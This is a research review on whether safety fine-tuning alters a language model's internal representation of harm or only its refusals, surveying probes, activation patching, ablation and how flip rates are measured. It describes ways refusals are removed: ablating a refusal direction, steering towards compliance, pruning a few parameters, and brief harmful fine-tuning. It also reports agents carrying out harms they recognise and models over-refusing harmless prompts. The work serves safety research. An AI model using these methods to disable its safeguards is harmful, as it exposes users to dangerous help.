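# Does safety fine-tuning change how a language model represents harm, or only how it responds?

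## What safety fine-tuning could change inside a model

Safety fine-tuning teaches a large language model to refuse harmful requests. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) over a very large body of text. Developers then train the model to answer questions and follow instructions, and include examples that teach it to decline requests such as one for help building a weapon. The effect on behaviour is fairly easy to measure, but the effect on the model's internal workings is harder to establish. Safety fine-tuning might change how the model represents harm, or it might leave that representation roughly as pretraining made it and connect it to refusal. The answer matters for safeguards because anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it again, and a short run on harmful examples is often enough to end the refusals.

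### From base model to aligned model

A base model is a language model that has been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions or refuse. It continues the text it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model named George W. Bush and then moved on to other subjects, including a gambling law and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave Bush's name and dates in office and stopped. A base model also continues a harmful request as text. The continuation might be a set of instructions, a list of similar questions or an indignant reply, since ordinary text contains all of these.

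Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce good answers to sample prompts, using the same next-token objective as pretraining. For a harmful prompt, the good answer is a refusal. Preference training uses comparisons between answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), set the early pattern. After supervised fine-tuning, the company trained a separate reward model to predict which answers human labellers would prefer, then used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. A later method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), drops the reward model and trains the language model on pairs of better and worse answers. Lambert notes that supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards one specific text, token by token, while preference training works on whole responses and also shows the model what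 to avoid.

In the narrow sense relevant to refusals, an aligned model has been through safety fine-tuning and normally refuses harmful requests. Safety data can be a small part of the fine-tuning data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the recipe for OLMo 3, an open model family, with 2.1 million supervised examples and 150,000 preference pairs. Of the supervised examples, 10,957, or about half a percent, come from CoCoNot, a safety dataset.

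Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 models at each released stage. On SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, an automated judge marked 39.0% of the base model's answers unsafe. The figure was 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, then rose with DPO and ended at 3.9% after reinforcement learning. The base model did not necessarily refuse the other 61% of requests, because the judge counted only substantive help as unsafe, so off-topic text counted as safe.

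### The parts of a transformer

Language models of this kind are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token position. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *No Two Devils Alike*, write the step at position *i* and layer *ℓ* as

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

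where *x* is the running vector, *a* the contribution of attention and *m* the contribution of the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The running vector is the residual stream. Attention moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads in each layer, and each head reads from earlier positions and writes what it finds into the current one. The MLP works on one position at a time and consists of neurons, each of which switches on for some pattern in the vector and adds a fixed contribution of its own. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks the next token from those scores, appends it and starts again.

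Each vector in the residual stream is a sum, so researchers can measure its component along a given direction, and remove or add that component. They can also swap vectors between runs, which is called activation patching. Leong and colleagues used this technique on Llama-2-7B-Chat, an aligned model with 32 layers. They wrote 55 harmful instructions and paired each with a harmless one that differed in as few words as possible, such as making a bomb and making a pie. They then copied vectors from the harmful run into the harmless run, one position and layer at a time, and measured how much more likely "Sorry" became relative to "Sure" as the next word. Information about the harmful words moved first to the marker that closes the user's turn, around layer 10. It reached the end of the prompt around layer 14 and became a signal for refusal in the layers above.

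### Three steps in a refusal

That trace suggests three steps: recognising harm, deciding to refuse and writing the refusal. A model recognises harm when its activations, the numbers in its residual stream, differ between harmful and harmless requests in a way that later layers can use. Recognition here doesn't imply any further understanding. The model decides to refuse when this difference turns into a signal favouring refusal over compliance. It then writes the opening words of the refusal and a continuation that keeps to them. Leong and colleagues also use three stages, but they count the conversion of harm into a refusal signal as part of recognition. Separating that conversion from recognition helps distinguish a change in how the model represents harm from a change in what that representation causes. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also supports this separation experimentally,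 reporting distinct directions for harmfulness and for refusal.

Each step can fail while the other two work:

| Step that fails | "How can I make a bomb?" | "How can I make a pie?" |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising harm | The activations resemble those for an ordinary recipe question, and the model answers | The activations resemble those for a dangerous request, and the model refuses |
| Deciding to refuse | The activations mark the request as harmful, no refusal signal follows, and the model answers | The activations mark the request as harmless, a refusal signal arises anyway, and the model refuses |
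| Writing the refusal | The response opens with an apology and goes on to give instructions | The response begins a recipe and slides into a stock apology |

When a model complies with a harmful request, its response alone does not show whether it failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and complied anyway. Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, is ambiguous in a similar way. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) fine-tuned the base model Llama-3.1-8B on a mixture of ordinary and safety data. Its refusal rate on XSTest, which contains harmless prompts with alarming wording, rose from 6.0% to 59.6%. The model may now represent those prompts as harmful, or it may now refuse on weaker evidence of harm, and the refusal rate alone does not show which.

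Agents that operate a computer through its screen can commit harms that the same model recognises when asked. *SEAM* (2026) reports that such agents carried out between 18% and 51% of the harmful tasks in its tests. For 81% to 89% of the harms they committed, the same model answered STOP when the experimenters showed it the relevant pages and asked. Part of this failure may still be one of recognition, because a model can recognise a harm when asked about it and have no usable trace of it when it acts. At the moment of confirming an action, the agents answered STOP in 29% to 45% of harmful tasks if the decisive fact was on the current page, but in only 2% to 14% if it had appeared in an email several screens earlier.

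Failures in writing the response are easier to see. Leong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat in two ways, using ten examples each time, then supplied the opening words of a refusal to test whether the model would complete it safely. Both versions often failed to, and one continued with harmful content almost every time. Models that print their reasoning can also give harmful help there even when the final answer refuses, so Latif and colleagues score the reasoning and the answer separately.

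### What "shallow" can mean

Researchers often describe safety fine-tuning as shallow. The word covers at least five claims:

- Training changes the weights only a little. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024) examined the weight updates in MLP layers, using text from an artificial grammar. The updates fell mostly in the left null space of the earlier weight matrix, which means that they wrote to directions where that matrix had produced no output.
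- Training affects only the first output tokens. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave "shallow safety alignment" this meaning, and *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers a mathematical argument for why supervised fine-tuning and DPO would produce it.
- Refusal depends on few components. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, isolated about 3% of the parameters in Llama-2 chat models. Removing them raised the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that obtain a harmful answer, from zero to over 90%, and general ability barely suffered. Nguyen and colleagues cite other estimates, from fifty attention heads down to a single neuron.
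- The representation of harm stays as pretraining left it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, three base models scored 0.907 to 0.944 and their aligned versions 0.946 to 0.976.
- Later training removes the refusals easily. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and six gradient steps took its attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%.

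Experiments do not support the idea that refusals are easy to remove because they depend on so few parts of the model. Wei and colleagues froze the parameters they had isolated and fine-tuned the rest of the model, but this protected refusals only against minor changes. They suggest that fine-tuning may create new pathways around the original mechanism. Lee and colleagues froze 18 of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, including the depth at which they had been able to restore refusal in a compromised copy. After fine-tuning on a hundred harmful examples, the model refused at most 1% of harmful test prompts, compared with 92% to 96% before. A small set of parameters can therefore be necessary for refusal in the original model without being the only place where later fine-tuning can undermine it.

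The other claims do not imply one another either. An effect that shows only in the opening words could still require hundreds of components acting together. A small edit to an early layer could reshape the representation of harm, because its effects pass through every later layer, while a large edit near the output might change only the wording. How easily refusal can be removed is particularly weak evidence about what happened to the representation. Even if safety fine-tuning had rebuilt the representation completely, a later fine-tune could remove refusal by breaking just one of the three steps, the link from the representation to refusal. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) argue in the survey *EvalSafetyGap* that findings of localised components support the view that some refusal behaviour is modular, but do not show that safety as a whole is an added filter.

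### The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis

The suspicion that safety fine-tuning changes only how a model responds comes from work mostly about helpfulness. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on only 1,000 examples, and human judges found its answers as good as GPT-4's, or better, in 43% of comparisons.

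Thirteen of the 1,000 examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests, yet the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. Thirteen examples can hardly have taught it what harm is, so it presumably learned most of what it knows about harm in pretraining. It responded safely to only six of the ten prompts with malicious intent, and it did worse where the intent was implicit. Ten prompts are too few to be strong evidence, but the pattern suggests that a handful of examples is enough to teach a model to refuse obviously harmful requests but not less obvious ones.

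Lambert rejects the hypothesis as an account of modern training. A few thousand examples can change a model's style and raise some scores, but reinforcement learning now uses a growing share of computing power and produces long chains of reasoning that improve performance on hard problems. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) makes the narrower criticism that the supporting studies show superficial methods work to some degree but don't measure how much of alignment is superficial.

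For Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, the trouble lies in undefined terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". Supporters had pointed variously to small amounts of data, small numbers of changed parameters and the power of prompts alone. The paper puts all of these on one scale, the length of a program. For a task *T*, a target score *δ* and a model with weights *θ*, it defines

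$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min\{\text{length}(P) : P \text{, given } \theta \text{, scores at least } \delta \text{ on } T\}$$

The hypothesis, then, is that many tasks that would otherwise need a long program need only a short one once the program can use the pretrained model. The tests covered mathematics, translation and instruction following, but not refusal, and programs of about 151 kilobytes did well on some of these tasks. Even if a short program were enough for refusal, that would not settle the main issue, because the program could either answer certain prompts with an apology or connect an existing representation of harm to the decision to refuse. These two different changes to the model may take about the same number of bits.

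### Three hypotheses and what each predicts

The word "superficial" is too imprecise to describe how safety fine-tuning changes refusals, so it helps to separate three hypotheses. The surface-response hypothesis, which derives from the claim in *LIMA*, holds that safety fine-tuning makes refusal wording more likely after certain cues, and that the model's representation of harm plays no special part. The new-role hypothesis holds that pretraining produces structure that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests but has little influence on whether the base model refuses, and that safety fine-tuning makes refusal depend on this structure. The rebuilding hypothesis holds that safety fine-tuning changes the representation itself, by moving the boundary between harmful and harmless requests or by encoding harm in different directions and components.

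Three kinds of experiment can help determine whether safety fine-tuning changes a model's representation of harm or only its responses. Researchers use probes to test what they can read from the model's activations. They use component interventions, such as ablation (removing a component's contribution while the model runs) and activation patching, to test what those components do. In harmful fine-tuning, they train an aligned model on harmful requests with compliant answers to see what survives that training.

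| Hypothesis | Probes | Component interventions | Harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface response | Base and aligned models separate harmful from harmless prompts about equally well and in the same way | Removing harm information barely changes refusals; the parts that produce the opening words matter | Refusals end and harm information stays where it was |
| New role | As for surface response | The same component has a weak effect on refusal in the base model and a strong one in the aligned model | Refusals end, harm information stays, and the components that carry it lose their effect on refusal |
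| Rebuilding | The aligned model separates the prompts better or along other directions, and a probe from the base model transfers badly | Parts with strong effects in the aligned model carry little harm information in the base model | Harm information falls back towards the base model's level, unless the fine-tune cuts only the link to refusal |

Probes can provide evidence against rebuilding, but they can't distinguish a surface response from a new role, because both leave the representation unchanged. High probe scores are also easy to get and may partly reflect vocabulary. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, a classifier that saw only which words a prompt contained scored 0.834 to 0.846, not far below the probes on the base models.

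Component interventions distinguish the three hypotheses better, provided that researchers run them on both the base model and the aligned one. A component's strong effect on refusal in the aligned model is compatible with all three hypotheses unless researchers know what the component did before safety fine-tuning. If it already carried harm information but had little effect on refusal, the result supports the new-role hypothesis. If it already had the same effect on refusal, none of the three hypotheses describes it well, and the training must have changed something else in the model.

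Harmful fine-tuning is informative mainly when refusals disappear and researchers then check what information about harm remains in the model. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) explains that this check is needed because a model can respond less safely without losing its information about harmfulness. The result can also vary by layer. After one of the two fine-tunes that Leong and colleagues ran, harm stayed readable in the middle layers but became much less readable above layer 19, so researchers who claim that the representation survived should specify the layers.

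The answer may also differ between kinds of request. Ordinary text often describes bomb-making as dangerous, so a base model can learn to represent it that way before safety fine-tuning. That text may contain no clear distinction that matches a developer's rule against giving out a celebrity's home address. Safety fine-tuning could therefore change how the model uses an existing representation in the first case, but have to create a new one in the second.

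## How causal effects and flip rates are measured

The surface-response, new-role and rebuilding hypotheses differ in how strongly a component should affect refusal before and after safety fine-tuning. To compare the two stages, researchers need measures that work both in an aligned model, which refuses most harmful requests, and in a base model, which refuses very few. Some common measures make the aligned model look more sensitive to an intervention simply because it starts with more refusals that the intervention can remove.

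### Directions and probes

Many experiments begin by finding a direction in activation space, usually as a difference in means. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model they studied. They recorded the residual stream *x* at each layer *ℓ*, at the token positions just after the instruction, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one:

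$$r^{\ell} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} x^{\ell}(t) \;-\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{t \in S} x^{\ell}(t), \qquad \hat r^{\ell} = \frac{r^{\ell}}{\lVert r^{\ell} \rVert}$$

Here *H* is the harmful set, *S* is the harmless set, and $\hat r$ is the same direction scaled to length one. This gives a candidate direction for every layer and position. Arditi and colleagues kept the one that best suppressed refusal when they removed it and best induced refusal when they added it, with little other change in behaviour.

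An aligned model refuses the harmful instructions and answers the harmless ones, so the difference between the averages mixes harm with refusal. The selection step then favours directions that control refusal, so the method finds a refusal direction. To find a harmfulness direction, researchers need prompts where harm and refusal don't coincide, such as harmful requests that the model answers.

A linear probe also relies on a direction, *w*, but training chooses it to classify prompts:

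$$p(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

The function *σ* squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training adjusts *w* and *b* until *p* is high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. Researchers usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. It equals the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half:

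$$\text{AUROC} = P(p_H > p_S) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(p_H = p_S)$$

Lee and colleagues scored their probes on base and aligned models by AUROC, which depends only on how the probe ranks the prompts. If fine-tuning lowered every score by the same amount, AUROC would stay the same, but a fixed threshold might classify every prompt as harmless. Lee and colleagues saw something close to this when they trained probes on aligned models and applied them unchanged after harmful fine-tuning. Over 72 measurements, AUROC stayed between 0.750 and 0.995, but in 49 of them accuracy at the original threshold was 0.60 or lower.

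### Ablation, steering and patching

Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of prompts. Directional ablation removes only the part of each activation that lies along a chosen direction:

$$x' = x - \hat r\,(\hat r \cdot x)$$

Arditi and colleagues applied this at every layer and token position. Steering adds a multiple of a direction instead:

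$$x' = x + \alpha r$$

If *r* is a refusal direction, a positive *α* pushes the model towards refusal and a negative *α* pushes it towards compliance. Researchers can also scale individual neurons. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026) multiplied the activations of selected neurons by a number *m*, where 0 ablates the neuron, 1 leaves it unchanged and 2 doubles its activation.

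Ablating a component removes everything its output carries, which may include the prompt's language and topic as well as its harmfulness. Activation patching is more selective because it changes only what differs between two prompts. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. The clean run uses a prompt that produces the behaviour of interest, and the corrupted run uses a similar prompt that doesn't. The patched run repeats the corrupted run with one component's activation copied from the clean run. For refusal, the clean prompt is therefore the harmful one (the bomb) and the corrupted prompt is the harmless one (the pie).

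Researchers can also copy activations in the opposite direction, which can give a different result. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain that copying from clean to corrupted tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, while copying from corrupted to clean tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. Suppose a model refuses only when two attention heads both signal harm. Copying one head's activation from the bomb prompt into the pie run doesn't cause a refusal, because the other head still signals a harmless request. Copying one head's activation from the pie prompt into the bomb run stops the refusal. If either head were enough by itself, the first copy would cause a refusal and the second would not stop one.

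### The normalised effect and its sign

To measure a patch, researchers need a score for how close the model is to refusing. A common choice is the logit difference *L*, which is the logit (raw next-token score) of a refusing word such as "Sorry" minus that of a complying word such as "Sure". The normalised patching effect is

$$E = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}{L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

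An effect of 0 means the patch did not change the score, and an effect of 1 means it moved the score all the way to its clean value. A negative effect means the patch moved the score away from the clean value, and an effect above 1 means it moved the score past the clean value.

The sign of a causal effect is easy to misread because it depends on which run supplies the activation. Nguyen and colleagues start from the harmful run and copy in activations from the harmless one, so an effect of 1 means the model behaves as it does on the harmless prompt. A component with a positive effect in their results supports refusal, because replacing its activation weakened the refusal.

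The sign of the denominator also matters. A base model may score "Sorry" slightly higher on the harmless prompt than on the harmful one. The gap is then negative, so a patch that raises the refusal score gets a negative normalised effect. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) avoids the same problem in another task by dividing by the gap's absolute value.

Normalising can even reverse a conclusion about training. Suppose that researchers patch the same attention head in a base model and in its aligned version, with these invented results:

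| Model | Clean *L* | Corrupted *L* | Patched *L* | Raw effect | Gap | Normalised effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Aligned | 3 | −5 | −3 | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |

Safety fine-tuning made the head's raw effect ten times larger but its normalised effect smaller. The raw effect measures how far the head moves the model towards refusal, while the normalised effect measures how much of the model's distinction between the two prompts the head can restore. The aligned model distinguishes the prompts much more sharply, so the head's larger push restores a smaller share of that distinction.

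One reason to take raw logit effects seriously, given by Heimersheim and Nanda, is that components add their outputs to the residual stream, so each can easily change the logit difference by a fixed amount. But a larger raw effect in the aligned model does not show that the head itself changed. The head may write the same vector in both models, while later layers in the aligned model turn that vector into a bigger difference between "Sorry" and "Sure". The normalised effect is sensitive to small changes in the gap when the gap is small, as it is in base models. If the gap in the example had been 0.3 instead of 0.5, the same raw effect would have given a normalised effect of 0.67 instead of 0.4. A comparison of base and aligned models should therefore report the raw effect and the gap as well as their ratio.

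According to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The same logit change could therefore look negligible in a base model and decisive in an aligned one. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference but warn that a patch can raise it just by damaging the model. The corrupted run strongly favours the complying word, and general damage tends to lower that word's logit, which raises the difference. Checking the two logits separately guards against this.

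### A faster estimate

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component and position. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes how sensitive the score is to each activation. The estimate for an activation *a* is

$$\hat\Delta = (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \nabla_a L$$

where the gradient $\nabla_a L$ comes from the corrupted run. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, calculated a speed-up of about 30,000 times for testing every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model. Nanda proposed the method for generating hypotheses that slower tests would then check.

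The estimate assumes that the score changes linearly with the activation, which it often doesn't. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found only a weak correlation between estimated and measured effects (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were on average about twice the measured effects. *AtP* (2024) identifies two ways the method misses important components. When a head's attention is saturated, the gradient poorly predicts the effect of a real patch, and when a component has large positive and negative effects, they can cancel.

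Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

where *Δ* is the true effect, *δ* is the change in the activation, *H* contains the second derivatives of the score and *Φ* is a smaller remainder. They divide the size of the first term by the size of the estimate to get a reliability score. When it approaches 1, the estimate may have the wrong size or even the wrong sign. They traced most of the error to the way the rest of the network responds to the patch. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the patched component, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

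This makes it especially difficult to compare base and aligned models. Safety fine-tuning may alter the later layers, so the estimate for an unchanged component could be wrong by different amounts in the two models. Nguyen and colleagues used attribution patching only to shortlist attention heads, then measured the heads' effects by activation patching. They report that the effects of many components changed sign between the estimate and the measurement.

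### Counting flips

The logit difference concerns only the first word of a response. To find out whether a model really refuses, researchers let it write a full response and classify the result. A flip is a prompt on which an intervention changes the decision. Suppose there are *N* prompts, of which the unaltered model refuses *R*. An intervention turns *a* refusals into answers and *b* answers into refusals. Then

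$$\text{flip rate over all prompts} = \frac{a+b}{N}$$

$$\text{flip rate over baseline refusals} = \frac{a}{R}$$

$$\text{net change in refusal} = \frac{b-a}{N}$$

In an invented example, an aligned model refuses 180 of 200 harmful prompts. Ablating a component turns 90 of those refusals into answers and 4 answers into refusals. The base model refuses 16 of the 200, and the same ablation turns 8 of those refusals into answers.

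| Model | Refused at baseline | Refusal to answer | Answer to refusal | Net change | Flips, all prompts | Flips, baseline refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 180 | 90 | 4 | −43 points | 47% | 50% |
| Base | 16 | 8 | 0 | −4 points | 4% | 50% |

The ablation removed exactly half of each model's original refusals. The net change in refusal rate suggests that the component matters about ten times as much in the aligned model, but the base model originally refused only 16 prompts, so its rate could not have fallen by more than 8 percentage points.

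Measuring the flip rate over baseline refusals makes the comparison fairer, but the base model's rate then rests on only 16 prompts. The 95% confidence interval for 8 flips out of 16 is about 28% to 72%, compared with 43% to 57% for 90 out of 180. The 16 prompts may also be unusual, since even a base model refused them.

The absolute and relative changes in a refusal rate can lead to different conclusions. In one of Herring and colleagues' experiments, ablating selected neurons cut refusals by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct from 72.7% to 12.1%. In the base version, ablating neurons chosen by the same procedure cut refusals from 12.1% to 3.0%. The absolute reductions were 60.6 and 9.1 points, but the relative reductions were 83% and 75%. Herring and colleagues conclude that the intervention had no meaningful effect on refusal in base models. That may well be right, since the base model refused only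 about a dozen prompts, but the relative reductions do not show it. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) plots both the absolute change and the fraction of baseline refusals removed, which is useful when the refusal rate itself changes during training.

Flips in each direction need separate counts because they can cancel out. An ablation that turned 20 refusals into answers and 20 answers into refusals would leave the refusal rate unchanged, even though it changed the decision on 40 prompts. The flip rate also depends on which prompts are in the denominator. The 4 new refusals in the aligned model are 2% of all 200 prompts, but 20% of the 20 prompts it originally answered.

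### Flips that happen anyway

Some prompts flip without any intervention. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 876 harmful prompts under 20 settings, which combined five random seeds with four temperatures (a higher temperature makes token choice more random). The decision changed at least once on 32% of the prompts. When a different model judged the responses, the rate was 27.3%, and it ranged from 18.4% to 27.7% across the four models tested with that judge.

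These numbers overstate the noise in a typical ablation experiment. Larsen counts a prompt as flipped if any of the 20 responses differs from the others, whereas an ablation experiment usually compares two. Larsen also sorts responses into refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. Treating partial compliance as refusal cuts the average flip rate over the four models from 24.9% to 11.4%. Instability also varied by topic, affecting nearly 90% of copyright-related prompts but none of the 15 about self-harm.

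Many intervention experiments set the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks the highest-scoring token. This reduces noise, but between 4.9% and 12.0% of Larsen's prompts still flipped across five runs at that setting, probably because of tiny rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic. The judge also caused some of the flips. For nine prompts, it gave inconsistent labels to five identical responses from Qwen 2.5 7B. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar level of noise in one checkpoint from their comparison of training methods, where 18 of 256 harmless prompts (7%) went from refusal to compliance between two runs with matched hardware, precision and software.

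In the invented example, a flip rate of 7% would produce 14 flips in 200 prompts without any ablation. The ablation produced only 8 in the base model, so that result could be noise. Noise may be lower on harmful prompts in a base model, but researchers can't assume so. They need to run the unaltered model at least twice and count the flips between those runs in the same way. The aligned model lost 90 refusals, far more than noise of this size would explain.

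Repeated runs do not show whether the choice of component matters, because removing any comparable part of the network might also disrupt refusal. *SafeEvo* (2026) tests this by ablating a set of components identified as important and, separately, a random set with the same number of active units in each weight matrix. An empty ablation, which runs the intervention code but removes nothing, reproduced the original responses exactly. The refusal rates were:

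| Model | No ablation | Identified components ablated | Random components ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 55.35% | 0.00% | 37.74% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61.01% | 0.63% | 22.64% |
| Mistral-Instruct-v0.1 | 35.85% | 0.63% | 42.14% |

In Qwen, the targeted ablation removed 60 points, while random damage removed 38. Without the random-damage control, the full 60-point drop would have seemed specific to the identified components. The experiment used only one random draw per model, so it doesn't show how much the effect of random damage varies between draws.

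### Which responses count as refusals

All these figures depend on the classifier used to identify refusals. The simplest method is string matching, which checks for phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Arditi and colleagues used it alongside a separate safety score from Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, because a response without these phrases may still be incoherent or harmless.

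Degraded output can make refusal scores misleadingly low or high. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found that ablating any single attention head left refusal intact. Ablating the entire first attention layer, or every attention layer, brought the refusal score to zero, but only because the model wrote gibberish. When Herring and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct strongly away from refusal, its output became so repetitive that their keyword classifier recorded 98% refusals, up from 65.7% before steering.

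The classifier can also misclassify coherent responses, because a model may redirect the user, give a general warning or write something harmless on the topic without using a stock refusal phrase. Lee and colleagues compared a refusal classifier with Llama Guard 3 on 91,090 responses to harmful prompts, and the two disagreed on 9,653. In 92% of the disagreements, the refusal classifier found no refusal but Llama Guard 3 rated the response safe. A response can also count as both a refusal and unsafe. In *SafeEvo*, 55.35% of the unaltered Llama model's responses counted as refusals and 48.43% as unsafe, which adds up to more than 100%.

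A safety classifier is the wrong tool for measuring refusals of harmless prompts, because such a refusal is safe content. Nguyen and colleagues applied string matching and a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, to a fine-tuned Gemma model's responses to alarming but harmless prompts. String matching counted 36.0% of the responses as refusals, while Llama Guard 3 flagged none. They also suggest that string matching may miss refusals by base models, which have not learned the stock refusal phrases. If so, using the same word list for a base model and its aligned version could exaggerate the difference in their refusal rates.

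Scoring refusal, harmfulness and coherence separately avoids much of this. Lee and colleagues, for instance, count a response as a coherent refusal only if it matches a refusal phrase and the original model assigns the text a reasonably high probability.

### Why a located effect is not a complete circuit

A circuit is the set of components that together produce a behaviour. A well-measured effect shows that a component influences refusal on the prompts tested, but the measurement can miss the rest of the circuit for several reasons.

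The choice of prompts affects which components patching can identify. Patching between a request for bomb-making instructions and a request for pie-making instructions reveals components that respond to the difference between the two. A component that recognises a request for instructions is equally active on both, so patching it changes nothing, even if the model could not refuse without it.

Other components may also compensate for an intervention. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which have little effect until another head stops working and then replace part of its effect. In one study, the backup made up about 70% of the lost effect, so an ablation would have shown only about 30% of the original head's contribution. If researchers leave components that oppose the behaviour out of a proposed circuit, the circuit can appear to account for the whole behaviour with only half of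 the components that support it.

Zhang and Nanda tested how much of a circuit patching recovers, using one that earlier researchers had mapped. The circuit is a set of attention heads in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". It includes three main heads that copy the right name to the output and two that detect the repeated name. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by swapping names and measured the probability of the right answer, patching found one of the three copying heads and neither of the two detectors. When they corrupted it with random noise, patching found none of the copying heads and one of the detectors, so each method missed four of the five heads.

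To test whether a proposed circuit is complete, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend corrupting everything outside it, over a wide range of prompts, and checking that the behaviour survives. Patching from an aligned model into a harmfully fine-tuned copy shows where refusal can be restored but, like other patching, doesn't identify everything that refusal needs.

An incomplete circuit is especially misleading when researchers want to know what training changed. Suppose pretraining produces an attention head that signals harm, and safety fine-tuning produces a neuron in a later layer that turns this signal into a refusal. Ablating the head would stop refusals in the fine-tuned model but have no effect on them in the base model, even though the head is the same in both. The result would correctly show that the head has a new role, but researchers who tested only the head would miss the neuron responsible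 for it.

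## Comparing weights and output probabilities before and after safety training

Ablation and patching test only the components researchers choose, whereas comparing two versions of a model can cover the whole model. Researchers can subtract the weights before safety fine-tuning from the weights after it, or give both versions the same text and compare the probabilities they assign to the next token. Published comparisons mostly find that the weights change very little and that the probabilities change most in the first few words of a response. These two findings make up much of the case for calling safety fine-tuning shallow, but neither identifies the computation that produces a refusal.

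### A synthetic language of tasks and concepts

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, by Jain, Lubana and colleagues, gave an early account of what the weight change does. It starts from the observation that whether a request is unsafe depends on the task and its object together. "Design a bomb" is unsafe, but "design a cycle" and "provide the history of bombs" are not.

To control this combination exactly, the researchers trained a small transformer on an artificial language. Each input contained text tokens generated by a random grammar and task tokens, each of which specified a fixed rule for replacing every symbol in the text with another. The grammar had two kinds of branch, and some task tokens counted as safe with text from one branch and unsafe with text from the other, so the model had to use both parts of the input.

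The model first learned the language and then learned to follow instructions. Safety fine-tuning came last, in three versions:

- Supervised safety fine-tuning trained the model to answer unsafe inputs with a "null" token, which stood in for a refusal.
- Unlearning did the same and also pushed down the probability of the unsafe answer.
- DPO trained the model to favour the null token over the unsafe answer, relative to the preferences of the instruction-tuned model.

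Jain and colleagues then computed the weight change

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{safety}} - W_{\text{instruct}}$$

for the first matrix of the MLP in each of the last two layers. The change wrote mainly to output directions that the old matrix had barely used. Further training on ordinary instructions, which served as a control, produced a change that used those directions much less. The safety change also responded strongly to unsafe inputs and hardly at all to safe ones, and this contrast was sharper with DPO and with a higher learning rate.

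### What a null space is

A two-dimensional example shows how such a change works. Take these invented matrices:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

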